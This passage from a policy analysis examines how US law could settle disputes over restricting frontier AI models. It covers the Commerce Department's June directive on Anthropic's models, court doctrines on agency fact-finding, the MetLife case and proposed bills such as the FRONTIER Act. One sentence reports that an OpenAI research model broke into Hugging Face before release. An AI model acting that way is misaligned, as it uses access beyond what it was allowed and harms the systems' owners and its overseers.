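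The arrangement resembles the FDA's rules for clinical trials more than its rules for selling drugs, because a developer may go ahead unless the government objects, and an objection takes effect immediately. But the FDA must explain a clinical hold in writing and answer the sponsor's response, both by fixed deadlines. The published parts of the AI arrangement contain no such duties. The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the current system worse in some ways, because a formal regime would require public reasons and a chance to appeal.

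The best argument for the government is that Commerce acted quickly, three days after Anthropic released the models. If the bypass had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, hackers could have done damage while officials held hearings or drafted a rule, and switching the model off later would not have undone it. A private letter also avoids publicizing a bypass that developers have not yet fixed. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

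This argument supports letting an official act first and explain later, but it doesn't explain why Commerce still gave the public no detailed reasons after Anthropic had blocked the technique. By then Anthropic had published its own account, which the government mostly left unanswered. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Congress is considering bills that would create such a process.

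### Forecasts and legal power in the Fable case

Anthropic probably knew more than anyone in government about what Fable 5 could do. It had built the model, designed its safeguards and, once the dispute began, compared it with at least eight other models. If the party with the better forecast held the power in such disputes, Anthropic should have had a good chance of keeping Fable available while the two sides compared evidence.

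The directive changed the default before discussions began. On the morning of 12 June anyone could use the model unless the government objected, but by the evening foreigners needed a licence to use it. Anthropic lost sales every day the discussions continued. Even if it was completely right about the bypass, it would have had a strong reason to offer a new classifier and closer cooperation in return for a quick end to the controls.

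The government may also have had the better forecast. It might have held intelligence about foreign agencies trying to use the models, which Anthropic could not have known. But the directive's effect on 12 June did not depend on how good the government's evidence was or whether it convinced anyone.

The reason for the withdrawal is equally uncertain. Officials may have accepted Anthropic's evidence, or its concessions may have satisfied them. Lutnick's reference to the risks "now presented" suggests that something had changed, but Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If the evidence was decisive, forecasting affected the outcome, but only after Anthropic's newest models had been largely out of use for more than two weeks.

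The GPT-5.6 case shows that the legal default can matter less than the government's ability to change it. The default stayed in OpenAI's favour throughout, since no order prevented it from launching the model on 26 June, but the company still waited. Two weeks earlier, it had seen the Commerce Department reverse the default for a competitor overnight.

By using a conditional power against one product, Commerce also gained something close to standing access to Anthropic's future models, which the executive order had not given it. Before June, Anthropic's cooperation with government testers was voluntary, with no stated penalty for refusing. After 30 June, Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, which covered future models as well as the two in dispute. Commerce did not have to show that any of the future models was above a threshold.

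## Settling a disputed classification

Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the Fable dispute in private. A company that can't negotiate a settlement can often ask a court whether the overseer had the power to act. American courts decide for themselves what a law means, but they usually accept an agency's technical findings. Because a case can take longer than a model stays on sale, the rule that applies during the dispute may matter more than the judgment.

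### Facts on which an agency's power depends

If a law lets a regulator restrict only AI models above a capability threshold, then whether a model is above the threshold is what lawyers call a jurisdictional fact, meaning a fact on which the regulator's power over the model depends. If the regulator's finding on that fact were final, it could extend its own power by wrongly placing a model above the threshold.

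The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Crowell v. Benson* (1932). Joe Knudsen hurt himself while splicing cable on a barge near Mobile, Alabama, and claimed compensation from the barge's owner, Charles Benson, under a federal law for maritime employees. Letus Crowell, a federal official, held a very informal hearing and decided that Knudsen was Benson's employee. A trial court heard the evidence afresh and decided that Knudsen wasn't. The Supreme Court approved of the trial court hearing the evidence afresh.

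*The Lost World of Jurisdictional and Constitutional Facts* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that the Court let officials settle ordinary facts, such as the extent of an injury, if they had substantial evidence. But a court had to hear its own evidence on whether Knudsen was an employee and whether the accident happened on navigable waters, because the agency had no constitutional power over the case unless both were true. The Federal Judicial Center notes that critics of the new agencies wanted courts to start afresh because agencies were less independent of politics than judges and had looser procedures.

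Under that approach, Heron's developer could make a judge hear the whole argument about its test scores again. The doctrine faded because nobody found a principled way to separate jurisdictional facts from other facts, so a company could call almost anything jurisdictional and reargue it in court, making the agency's own hearing pointless. Goldstein found that a leading casebook gave 51 pages to jurisdictional facts and a related doctrine in 1940, and none by 2011. Courts still decide a few such facts independently, including whether a person facing deportation is a US citizen.

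Goldstein argues that the country gave up close review of agencies' facts in exchange for better fact-finding inside the agencies. Commerce did not provide that fact-finding for its directive of 12 June, which took effect immediately and without detailed reasons. A court that deferred to the directive would have accepted a finding that nobody had tested.

### Which questions a judge will reopen

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended 40 years of deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Miller (2026) points out that the decision did not address whether courts owe deference to agencies' findings of fact. A court may therefore treat the legal and factual questions in a dispute about a threshold very differently.

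| Question | Example | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| What the law means | Do Heron's attempts with the outside laboratory's tools count? | The judge decides independently |
| What the evidence shows | Are six successes in ten enough to place Heron above the threshold? | The judge accepts the regulator's answer if it has adequate evidence and reasons |
| What may happen to national security | Will a foreign agency get round Heron's safeguards? | The judge gives the government's prediction great weight |

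Courts defer especially to the government's predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried waste would stay in place, reasoning that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, but the Court accepted the government's inference that China might.

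A developer may therefore gain little in court from having a better forecast than the government's. Its lawyers will do better if they can make the dispute about the wording of the rule rather than the evidence. For example, if OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had been a statute, a judge would have decided independently whether High cyber capability alone required the misalignment safeguards.

Courts can review some decisions only on limited grounds. The 2018 export control law exempts actions taken under it from the usual statute on judicial review. If the June directive rested on that law, as seems likely, Anthropic could probably have argued only that Commerce had exceeded its authority under that law or violated the Constitution.

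### MetLife and the missing forecast

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators. The council can designate a nonbank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat" to U.S. financial stability. In December 2014 it voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, a life insurer, after 12 meetings with the company and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. MetLife challenged the designation in court.

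MetLife first argued that it wasn't a financial company under the law, which defines one as a company with at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets coming from or related to financial activities. It wanted to exclude its foreign insurance business, which held more than 30 percent of its assets, from the calculation. The council replied that MetLife had described most of its subsidiaries as financial when it wanted a different legal status in 2000. The court agreed with the council that MetLife met the threshold.

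The council's forecast did much worse. The court could ask only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient test of whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision. Judge Collyer nevertheless rescinded the designation on three grounds in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

In its 2012 guidance, the council said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, based on its debts, its reliance on short-term funding and its existing supervision. In MetLife's case, the council assumed distress and considered only what would follow. It argued that requiring a probability of distress would set a "falsely precise" threshold. That is a reasonable worry, but the council also denied that it had changed its approach. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons.

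The council also never projected the losses. It added up what others could lose, including $30.6 billion in one type of security, without subtracting the collateral that would protect some of them. From these totals it concluded that the damage to the economy would be severe. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

The third ground was that the council had refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife, although the company argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to get into financial trouble.

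These three failures correspond to the chance of harm, the size of the loss and the cost of oversight in the rule for when oversight is worth imposing. The council couldn't have estimated the rule's fourth quantity, the share of the loss that oversight would prevent, because the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written the standards MetLife would have to meet.

The court held the council to its own guidance. It did not find that MetLife was safe, or that the statute itself required the council to estimate the probability of distress. On appeal, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the statute allowed for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises, and that the guidance had never committed the council to assessing the likelihood of distress or specific losses. The council dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher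 court settled the question.

The council then changed its guidance twice, although Congress did not change the standard. In December 2019 the council committed itself to assessing the likelihood of distress, and to designating a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. In November 2023, under another administration, it removed both requirements, so it no longer had to make these forecasts.

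If the council doesn't have to estimate how likely a company is to fall into distress, it could designate any company large enough to do damage, however well run. But if it waits until distress is likely, it may act too late for supervision to help, and a public finding that an insurer will probably fail could start a run on it. An AI law that covers any model that "could" cause a catastrophe would let whoever writes the guidance decide whether the overseer must estimate a probability. Legislators should decide that themselves, along with how high the probability must be.

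The ruling came 15 months after the designation. That delay is tolerable for an insurer, but many AI models are obsolete by then.

### Who pays while the tests run

Suppose Heron's developer estimates a 1 percent chance that Heron has a dangerous capability, the overseer estimates 10 percent, and a test that would settle the question takes 60 days. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost $50 million and would prevent a $2.5 billion loss if Heron had the capability. If both amounts grow in proportion to the length of the delay, a 60-day delay would cost about $33 million and prevent a loss of about $1.67 billion if Heron had the capability.

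The default could let the release proceed, stop it, or limit it to vetted customers. Suppose a limited release costs the developer $20 million in sales and removes 95 percent of the danger.

| Default for 60 days | Developer's cost | Public's expected loss if the chance is 1% | Public's expected loss if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release proceeds | None | $17 million | $167 million |
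| Release stops | $33 million | None | None |
| Limited release | $20 million | $1 million | $8 million |

If the release proceeds, the public bears all the risk and the developer keeps its sales. If the release stops, the developer loses those sales whether or not its forecast was right, and customers who would have found the model useful go without it. A limited release divides the burden, though customers without access may lose ground to competitors who have it.

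On the overseer's forecast, a limited release has the lowest expected combined cost to the developer and the public, at $28 million, and letting the release proceed would cost $138 million more. On the developer's forecast, a limited release costs about $4 million more than letting the release proceed. With these figures, a limited release is the cheapest default whenever the true chance is between about 1.3 and 16 percent, so the two sides can accept it without agreeing on a forecast.

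The default also affects how long the test takes. If sales continue during testing, the developer gains from every day it delays handing over the model. If sales stop, an overseer that loses nothing from the delay has little reason to hurry. If the test took 120 days, every figure in the table would double.

Limited release works only if the danger comes from customers. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face before it had any customers. For a danger like that, the equivalent compromise is to restrict what the model can reach inside the company and allow only closely monitored tests.

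### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a detailed interim procedure. As introduced, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

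The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect on delivery. The main steps would then be as follows.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of the request |
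| Provisional order lapses | After 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Final order lapses | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | Within 14 days |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill would keep the model restricted during the dispute, but the government would lose if it couldn't meet this burden of proof. Anthropic had neither this access to information nor this protection in June.

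The Secretary would, however, appoint the hearing officer and make the final decision. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A court could overturn a final order only under the lenient test in the MetLife case, and the order would normally stay in force during the lawsuit. For at least the first few weeks, the same official could make the forecast, restrict the model and judge the developer's objection.

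The expiry date protects well against an overseer that acts quickly and then does nothing. Its main weakness is that the order may expire before the evidence arrives. In the Heron example, a provisional order would lapse 15 days before the test ended. The Secretary would have to make a final finding without the result or let the release go ahead, and would be tempted to overstate the evidence. A better rule would tie the order's length to an agreed test, up to a maximum. It would shorten the order if the overseer caused delays and lengthen it if the developer did.

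The bill sets no limit on renewals, so a 90-day restriction could last for years. But each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, and the Secretary must publish final orders and renewals, with some redactions. An order also may not be repeated in provisional form unless the facts are materially different.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The bill sets no minimum probability, so a developer could estimate the chance at 1 percent and argue that this was not material, while the Secretary estimated 10 percent and argued that it was. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret the bill's words independently but would probably accept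 the Secretary's estimate if it was reasonable.

The bill also creates a problem like the one the council faced in the MetLife case. A final order must include an assessment that applies the Secretary's published methods for assessing such risks, but only if the Secretary has published any. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish them. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a fixed period.

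The bill would not cover Heron, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and Heron's developer used 3.6 × 10^25. The Secretary couldn't issue an order even if everyone agreed that Heron was dangerous. Heron's successor, at 1.2 × 10^26, would be covered. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could exempt ordinary models as computing got cheaper but could not add a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

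The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have stopped the June directive, because Lutnick later spoke of "diversion risks", and Commerce could argue that restricting exports based on who might obtain a model is a separate ground.

### What happens when a deadline passes

A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens when the overseer misses it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. It would let a developer release its model if the evaluator was late. This protects the developer from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means an overseer could lose a case because it has too few staff. A developer could even cause the evaluator to miss the deadline by answering its questions slowly.

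An AI law with this default should also let the overseer stop the work later, as regulators can with clinical trials. It should pause the review period while the overseer waits for information the developer owes. For open-weight models, the law should reverse the default, because a late objection would achieve nothing.

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines favour different sides. A provisional order lapses after 45 days even if the Secretary hasn't finished the hearing, which helps the developer. But if the Secretary misses the 14-day limit on a request to lift an order, the bill does not end the order automatically.

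### Panels and published forecasts

An independent technical panel could decide between the 1 percent and 10 percent forecasts. Its members would have no product to sell and no earlier decision to defend. A judge could defer to the panel's findings more confidently than to a single official's, because its fact-finding would be better.

It is hard to find people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that make them. The advocacy group ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* observes that no private market for independent assurance exists yet. ARI proposes that the government do this work first and transfer it to approved private assessors only if a healthy market develops.

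The FRONTIER Act would start with private assessors, requiring each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it a good reason to report problems. But the developer would choose its assessor, and the assessor would have no power to stop a release.

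The assessor wouldn't settle a dispute either, because the Secretary could reject its view. A panel could have more influence if the law made its estimate the starting point and required the overseer to explain any departure from it in writing. The panel would need a fixed membership so that neither side could pick a friendly expert once the dispute had begun.

Both sides could also publish their forecasts before the test. If Heron's developer had to explain its 1 percent forecast and the overseer its 10 percent forecast, outsiders might find that the two agreed about the model but disagreed about how many attackers would use it. If they disagreed about the model instead, the test would show which side had judged it better, and over many cases each side would build a track record.

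But people write forecasts differently when they know a court will read them. The council lost the MetLife case partly because it had published a promise about forecasting. A cautious agency might respond by publishing a range so wide that no test could contradict it, while a developer would have an incentive to report a number just below the cut-off. Attackers could also use a precise public forecast to choose which model to try. Sealed forecasts, which an auditor opens after the test, would reduce that risk and some of the distortion caused by expecting court review. They would be most useful for capabilities that a test can confirm.

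### Information that doesn't depend on the classification

An overseer can avoid many disputes if it needs less evidence to inspect a model than to ban it. Even the developer's estimate for Heron would justify the $1 million inspection in the earlier example, so the two sides would only have to argue about whether to release the model.

Developers might still resist an inspection because it could lead to a delayed or limited release. After OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 under a voluntary arrangement, officials asked the company to limit the release. A low threshold for inspection can become a low threshold for delay unless the law lets a developer proceed with a release during an inspection, or requires a separate order with written reasons to stop it.

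Standing rights to information go further, because the overseer can use them before anyone suspects a particular model. They also help with the problem in Crowell's case, because a developer has less reason to dispute a jurisdictional fact if the overseer's right to see the evidence doesn't depend on that fact.

The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this for the largest companies. Its duties depend on training compute, revenue and spending, which a company can mostly look up. Assessors would have access to unredacted materials at any time, and the government could demand the assessors' full reports and supporting evidence. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. None of this requires a finding that any model is dangerous. The official in charge could set minimum requirements for the companies' safety frameworks, though developers would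 choose many of their own risk thresholds.

The usual objection to such access rights is that they collect valuable secrets in one place, where a foreign intelligence service could steal them. That is a good reason to let inspectors read the most sensitive material at the company instead of taking copies. A more practical problem is finding enough experts to read it all. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have to write the rules, license the assessors and oversee them. An office with too few experts could miss an important test result even if it had the right to see every one.

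### Other bills before Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. The main proposals differ on where a disputed classification would be settled.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A working shutdown mechanism makes it safer to let a release proceed during a dispute, because the overseer can reverse its decision, except for weights that people have already downloaded. Congress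 would also have to reconcile this bill with the FRONTIER Act, which gives Commerce the power to issue emergency orders and generally rules out other routes.

Senate negotiators have drafted a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effect of the power to block would depend on who had the burden of proof. Heron, with a 1 to 10 percent chance of being dangerous, would probably go on sale if the government had to prove that a model was unsafe, but probably not if the developer had to prove that it was safe.

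The FRONTIER Act would also override state law, but more narrowly. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties under the federal rules. But states could no longer enforce their own requirements for transparency, audits or incident reports, even if the new federal office were slow to start work.

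The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress itself would make the forecast by deciding in advance which traits lead to superintelligence, and officials would only have to decide whether a system had one of them. That is easier than predicting how dangerous the system will become, but the list could be so broad that it bans harmless models, or so narrow that it misses a dangerous system that developed in an unexpected way. The bill would also have the most severe consequences of any of these proposals. A developer that found a precursor trait in its own model would lose the right to build it, so the law could not safely rely on developers to report such traits.
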